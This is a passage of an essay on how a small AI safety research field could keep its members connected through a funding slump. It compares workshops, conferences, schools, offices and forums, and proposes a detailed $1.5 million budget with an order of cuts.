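Established researchers may need the money least (Hinton had a professorship with or without CIFAR's support), but they supervise students and write their references. If Crane's finding about central scientists holds elsewhere, losing a few of them could cut off many others. A bigger worry is that one director and one patron choose everyone. If they choose badly, outsiders can do little until the next review, and NCAP's first came after about four years.

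Zador is a good advocate for invitation-only workshops because he has run both closed and open meetings. He argues in The Transmitter that most scientists grow up in a single community and don't realise how much its assumptions differ from other people's. An organiser who picks every participant can bring two such communities together in the right proportions, which is hard to do with an open call for papers.

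A closed group can harden its own mistakes. People who invite, review and hire one another have little reason to say that the whole approach is wrong, and anyone who does may not be invited back. Widrow's memory of the uncritical audience at Snowbird fits this worry, but Snowbird's organisers also invited the Bayesians. Nobody seems to have measured whether closed meetings harden mistakes more than open ones do, so the sensible precaution is to copy the invitation to the Bayesians, for instance by reserving ten of 60 places for people who doubt the field's main methods.

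Closed meetings also shut out newcomers, and organisers can largely fix this by rotating the places. In a field of 300 people, a 60-person workshop with the same guest list every year always excludes 240 of them. If 20 places go to a regular core and the other 40 rotate, with two workshops a year, each of the other 280 people could attend once every three and a half years. Some of the rotating places should go to people who apply without knowing an organiser.

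### Open conferences and the flood of AI-assisted papers

A stranger can get a hearing at an open conference by submitting good work. Open conferences are also the only meetings discussed here that can cover most of their own costs. Lightcone Infrastructure's 2025 conference for bloggers drew more than 600 people and made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000.

The income depends on attendance, though. Herbert reports in *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* that an effective altruism conference in the Netherlands cost €586 per person in 2024, when 381 people came, and €387 a year later, when 517 did. Much of the saving came from spreading fixed costs over more people. In a slump, attendance would fall and the cost per person would rise, so the organisers would have to raise prices just as people were losing their travel budgets.

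Open conferences also have a newer problem, which is that AI tools let people write a paper on an important open question without understanding the question or the proof. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the past two years. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers say they expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more if they did nothing. Submissions to two similar conferences had already risen by 50 and 66 percent. At ICLR, submissions rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

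After long arguments among its 99 members, STOC's programme committee voted for several experimental rules:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry the authors' names.
- Each paper needs a video in which an author explains it.
- Authors and reviewers may both use language models, but must disclose how.

In its *Author Video Instructions*, STOC asks for a video talk of 20 to 30 minutes, with a listed author visible on screen. The talk can't be AI-generated, though AI may help with the slides. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

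The limit of five papers per author doesn't seem to have solved the problem of volume. STOC received 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as before and slightly above the range the organisers expected. There might have been even more without the limit, but it does nothing to reduce submissions from large numbers of authors who each send one paper.

ICLR limits submissions from newcomers more directly. Authors may submit only one paper on which none of them is qualified to review for the conference. In 2026 about 20 percent of submissions, or roughly 4,000 papers, had no qualified author. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without a full review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by people on the programme committee. But they say many were excellent, so they limited such papers instead of banning them. *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS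 conferences* (Feige, 2026) proposes sorting submissions into tracks.

STOC's video rule is more interesting for a small field, because it tests whether authors understand their submissions. But watching every STOC video once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each committee member. The rule could also be unfair to people who speak poor English. LeCun's English was terrible in 1986, and under this rule a reviewer could have rejected his version of backpropagation because of the talk. A small conference could instead question authors live, with an interpreter if necessary. Spending ten minutes on each of 90 shortlisted papers would take 15 hours.

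A slump in AI safety might not much reduce the number of machine-written papers submitted to conferences, because they cost almost nothing to produce and people could send them without caring about the subject. If 300 researchers ran their own conference with three reviews per paper, each researcher would have to write two reviews if they received 200 submissions, and 20 if they received 2,000. They would need some limit on submissions from the start.

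### Staying in the mainstream

Researchers who stay at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR keep showing their work to people who don't already agree with them. This was probably NCAP's best tactical choice. But a subject can fall out of favor at these conferences, as neuroscience and later neural networks did at NIPS, and a small subject is even easier to overlook among 60,000 submissions.

When that happened, both groups started a small meeting of their own and kept submitting papers to NIPS. AI safety researchers could do the same cheaply. They could also keep volunteering as reviewers, which costs no money, so someone who understands the subject might review the next student's paper.

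People already going to a big conference don't need separate plane tickets for a workshop attached to it, which could cut the workshop's cost by nearly half. But the workshop needs enough safety researchers at the conference, and employers will stop paying for their trips once the conference stops accepting safety papers.

### Summer schools and shared offices

Grossberg recommended summer schools partly as a way to get rival camps to judge one another's work. The Human-Aligned AI Summer School in Prague is AI safety's shorter version of the connectionist schools. It lasts four days, is mostly for doctoral students and researchers from nearby fields, and planned its sixth edition for July 2026.

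Training is of little use, however, if there are no jobs afterwards. A field of 300 people that loses 10 percent of them a year has 30 vacancies a year. If employers fill only half, a yearly school for 40 would train more than twice as many people as could find work. A school every second year, roughly how often the connectionists held theirs, would train an average of 20 people a year for those 15 jobs. The organisers could also prefer doctoral students who already have several years of funding. Some graduates would still have to leave, but people who leave can return, as LeCun did in 2002.

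AI Safety Camp offers cheaper training, and its organisers make a point of reaching people outside Berkeley and London. The next edition's basic budget is $126,000 for 150 participants, or $840 each for about three months of part-time work. However, participants get far less time with leading researchers than they would at a residential school.

Shared offices are the cheapest way for people who live nearby to meet in person. Open Philanthropy gave about $250,000 for an office and events in Toronto and $280,000 for FAR Labs in Berkeley. If $250,000 pays for 40 desks for 250 working days, each desk costs $25 a day. Any meeting that people have to fly to costs many times more per person per day.

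But if the field has ten people at each of 30 sites, an office in one city is useful to only ten of them. The rest would have to give up their jobs and move when jobs are hard to find. The best argument for moving is that many of them might lose those jobs anyway, and that the San Diego group achieved a great deal once Norman's money had brought the right people to one town. Offices are still a poor way to connect scattered researchers, but they make sense where researchers have already gathered, as in Berkeley and London, especially if tenants can pay some of the rent.

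### Forums and archives

Lightcone Infrastructure makes the strongest case for online forums. It estimates that in 2017 a newcomer needed more than 200 hours to learn the basics of alignment from public material, if that was possible at all, because most of the knowledge was shared in conversations with a few core researchers. By 2020, it estimates, many people could learn them in 20 to 30 hours of reading on LessWrong. Lightcone runs the site, but its general point is believable. Forums most help students who live far from other researchers.

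Forums might be better at sustaining contact than at starting it. Hinton and LeCun had to meet before they could work together, and the people on Touretzky's mailing list had often met already. Some evidence suggests otherwise. In 2023 Open Philanthropy surveyed about 350 people it thought were doing promising work, mostly on AI safety and similar problems, and asked what had influenced them most. About 70 listed effective altruism conferences among their top four influences, about 40 listed LessWrong, and about 45 listed the writing of its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

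So online writing does draw people in. But the survey left out everyone who read the site and drifted away, and it didn't ask how people had met their collaborators. The experiments on small groups suggest that talking in person is the more reliable way to start joint work.

A meeting can also liven up a forum. In November 2025, 41 writers paid to stay at Lighthaven for a month and publish something every day. They wrote 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month. Readers gave those posts an average score of 50, compared with 28 for the rest.

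Forums also receive a lot of machine-written text. The amount of new material sent to LessWrong more than tripled in 2025, and much of it broke the site's rules on AI content. Its staff built tools that cut the time moderators spend by about 40 percent. If that saving applies to each post, three times as many posts would still mean almost twice as much work. A forum for a few hundred known researchers could avoid most of this by approving people before they join, as the Connectionists mailing list did, but it should still let strangers read the posts.

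A preprint archive is less of a worry. Pollack had to build the Neuroprose archive because the connectionists had nothing like it, but today's general preprint servers cover many sciences and wouldn't close because one small field was out of fashion.

### A budget of $1.5 million

Suppose AI safety research shrinks to 300 people at 30 sites. Their employers still pay their salaries, and donors provide $1.5 million a year, or $5,000 a person, to keep them in contact. The same $1.5 million would employ fewer than eight people at $160,000 a year each plus a fifth for payroll costs.

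The field couldn't afford its current style of meeting in a slump, either. CEA, the organisation behind the main effective altruism conferences, spent about £1.27 million (more than $1.5 million) on catering and venue alone for its 2023 London conference. One grant gave FAR.AI $900,000 a year for events and outreach, according to Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* (2024).

Cheaper meetings give a better idea of prices. The organisers of EAGxCDMX, a three-day conference for 182 people in Mexico City in 2025, listed about $117,000 of costs, a third of it for travel support. The rest comes to about $140 per person per day. Herbert's figure for Amsterdam comes to about $150 a day, at $1.16 to the euro. The budget therefore assumes $150 a day for meeting rooms, food and organisation. It also assumes $150 a night for a bed and $700 for an average return journey, both of which are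 guesses.

Two three-day workshops for 60 people each cost $192,000 at $1,600 a person, or $533 per participant-day. Open Philanthropy gave $166,500 for FAR.AI's two-day workshop before NeurIPS in 2023, which would cover 156 people at that daily rate. That is a believable size for the series, which suggests the rate is about right.

A two-week school for 40 students would cost $145,000, or about $300 per student-day. This estimate is based on ML4Good's eight-day training camps, which are free to participants and cost roughly €30,000 for about 20 people, or some $217 per participant-day. At that rate, 12 days for 40 students would cost $104,000. Student travel would add $28,000, and bringing in eight teachers for six nights each would add $13,000.

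Stanford got $165,000 for a summer programme on AI in 2025, according to Open Philanthropy, but a summer school could be cheaper. According to IPP Prague's *Travel, Stay & Fee*, participants in a 12-day science school pay €850 each, hotel included, and the institute makes no profit. With unpaid teachers and Prague prices, the whole school might cost about $80,000.

**A conference paid for by fees.** A three-day conference for 300 people costs $135,000 before travel. Fees would cover this if 200 people paid $600 and 100 students paid $150. Those prices are high for this community, since tickets in Amsterdam were about €120, less than a third of the cost. Donors would add $69,000, or $77 per participant-day, for travel and hotels for 60 people who have no travel money. Counting everybody's travel and hotels, the conference costs $480,000, which is again $533 per participant-day, and employers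 pay most of it.

**A staffed forum** would cost about $222,000 a year, or about $3 per researcher per working day. That covers $192,000 for one full-time programmer and moderator, including payroll costs, and perhaps $30,000 for hosting. LessWrong, which has far more readers, has budgeted about $120,000 for hosting and software.

These four items cost $628,000. The remaining $872,000 would fund a network about as large as CIFAR's neural network programme in 2016, with a little left over. The network could have 30 members, one from each site, who meet for three days three times a year and each get about $22,000 for research.

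| | Full budget | Half budget | Cost per participant-day | Main functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network meetings | $144,000 | $96,000 | $533 | unpublished results, criticism, will to continue |
| Network research money | $656,000 | $218,000 | – | keeping students in the field |
| 60-person workshops | $192,000 | $96,000 | $533 | unpublished results, criticism, will to continue |
| Two-week school | $145,000 | $73,000 | $300 | training, criticism |
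| Open conference | $69,000 | $69,000 | $77 to donors, $533 in all | publication, judging quality, recruiting |
| Forum | $222,000 | $126,000 | $3 per working day | unpublished results, reaching isolated people |
| Reserve | $72,000 | $72,000 | – | covering losses |
| Total | $1,500,000 | $750,000 | | |

### What goes first

If donors halve the budget, the network should first cut two-thirds of its research money. Members can apply for research grants elsewhere, even in a bad year, but few other funders would pay for their meetings. If the remaining $218,000 of research money were split 30 ways, each share would be too small to employ anyone. It would do more good to spend it on a year's pay for four or five people who have finished their doctorates and are looking for their next post.

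The second workshop is the next to cut, because it largely repeats the network meetings. Holding both workshops alongside NeurIPS might make it affordable to keep the second. If all the participants were already going to NeurIPS, the two workshops would cost $108,000 together, only $12,000 more than one separate workshop.

After that, the forum's one employee goes half-time and members share the moderating. Volunteers ran both of the connectionists' main mailing lists for years. The school moves to every second year, and the network gives up one of its three meetings.

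The conference keeps its travel grants, because the conference costs donors little and newcomers can attend without an invitation and publish a paper there. It also keeps its reserve, because fee income is risky. If half the conference's costs were fixed and only 200 people came, with the same mix of fees, the organisers would lose $22,500. The reserve could cover three years of such losses.

Cutting the school and the forum and spending the money on salaries would keep only four more of the field's 300 people. Someone who thinks jobs are the real bottleneck could reasonably prefer that, but the forum alone could be useful to nearly everybody.

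This order of cuts suits a field whose reviewers and employers have stopped believing in the research. If the field lacks only money, more of the budget should go to temporary salaries, because researchers can still find one another at ordinary conferences.

### What to build before a slump

Small closed meetings can wait, because people can start them during a slump. Hinton and Anderson held the La Jolla workshop during the first lean period, and Zador's group of postdocs and Hinton's NCAP both started in the second. Each needed some money and a person whose invitations people would accept.

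An open conference is much harder to start when few people are interested. It needs a reputation before anyone will pay to come, and its organisers need practice. Lightcone's conference for bloggers only just broke even in its first year. In its second, it made a profit and took about half as much of the core team's time. COSYNE's founders also needed several years to get organised. The Transmitter describes the weeks before the early meetings as a series of crises, until the founders set up programme committees and hired a part-time coordinator. AI safety's open meetings should have a legal body, a reserve and a trained successor for each organiser while all three are easy to find.

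Safety researchers also need to establish themselves at mainstream conferences before a slump. Building up a pool of reviewers who know the subject takes years, and the best time to do it is while those conferences are accepting safety papers.

The forums need a plan for closure. Habryka has promised to find somewhere suitable for LessWrong's contents if Lightcone shuts down, but doesn't expect to run the site for long on a much smaller budget. Before that happens, someone outside Lightcone should have a complete copy and know how to run a simple version of the site. LessWrong's recovery after 2016 shows that people can revive a nearly dead forum if the archive and some readers are still there.

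Buildings are the main thing to avoid acquiring. A mortgage or long lease has to be paid whether or not anyone uses the space, so an office that might have to survive a slump should have a short lease and several tenants.

A long-term funding commitment from a donor would be the most valuable thing to arrange early, because the field's donors could lose much of their wealth in the same crash that causes the slump. Five years of the halved budget would cost $3.75 million, which is less than the stipends and computing for one summer of MATS fellows and about 2.5 percent of what Coefficient Giving's technical team granted in 2025.

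Advanced AI may arrive soon, in which case money set aside for a slump might have done more good if spent now. This is a strong reason not to save a large share of the field's funds, but a weaker reason not to save 2.5 percent of a single year's grants, particularly since the donor could release the money for other work if the slump never came.
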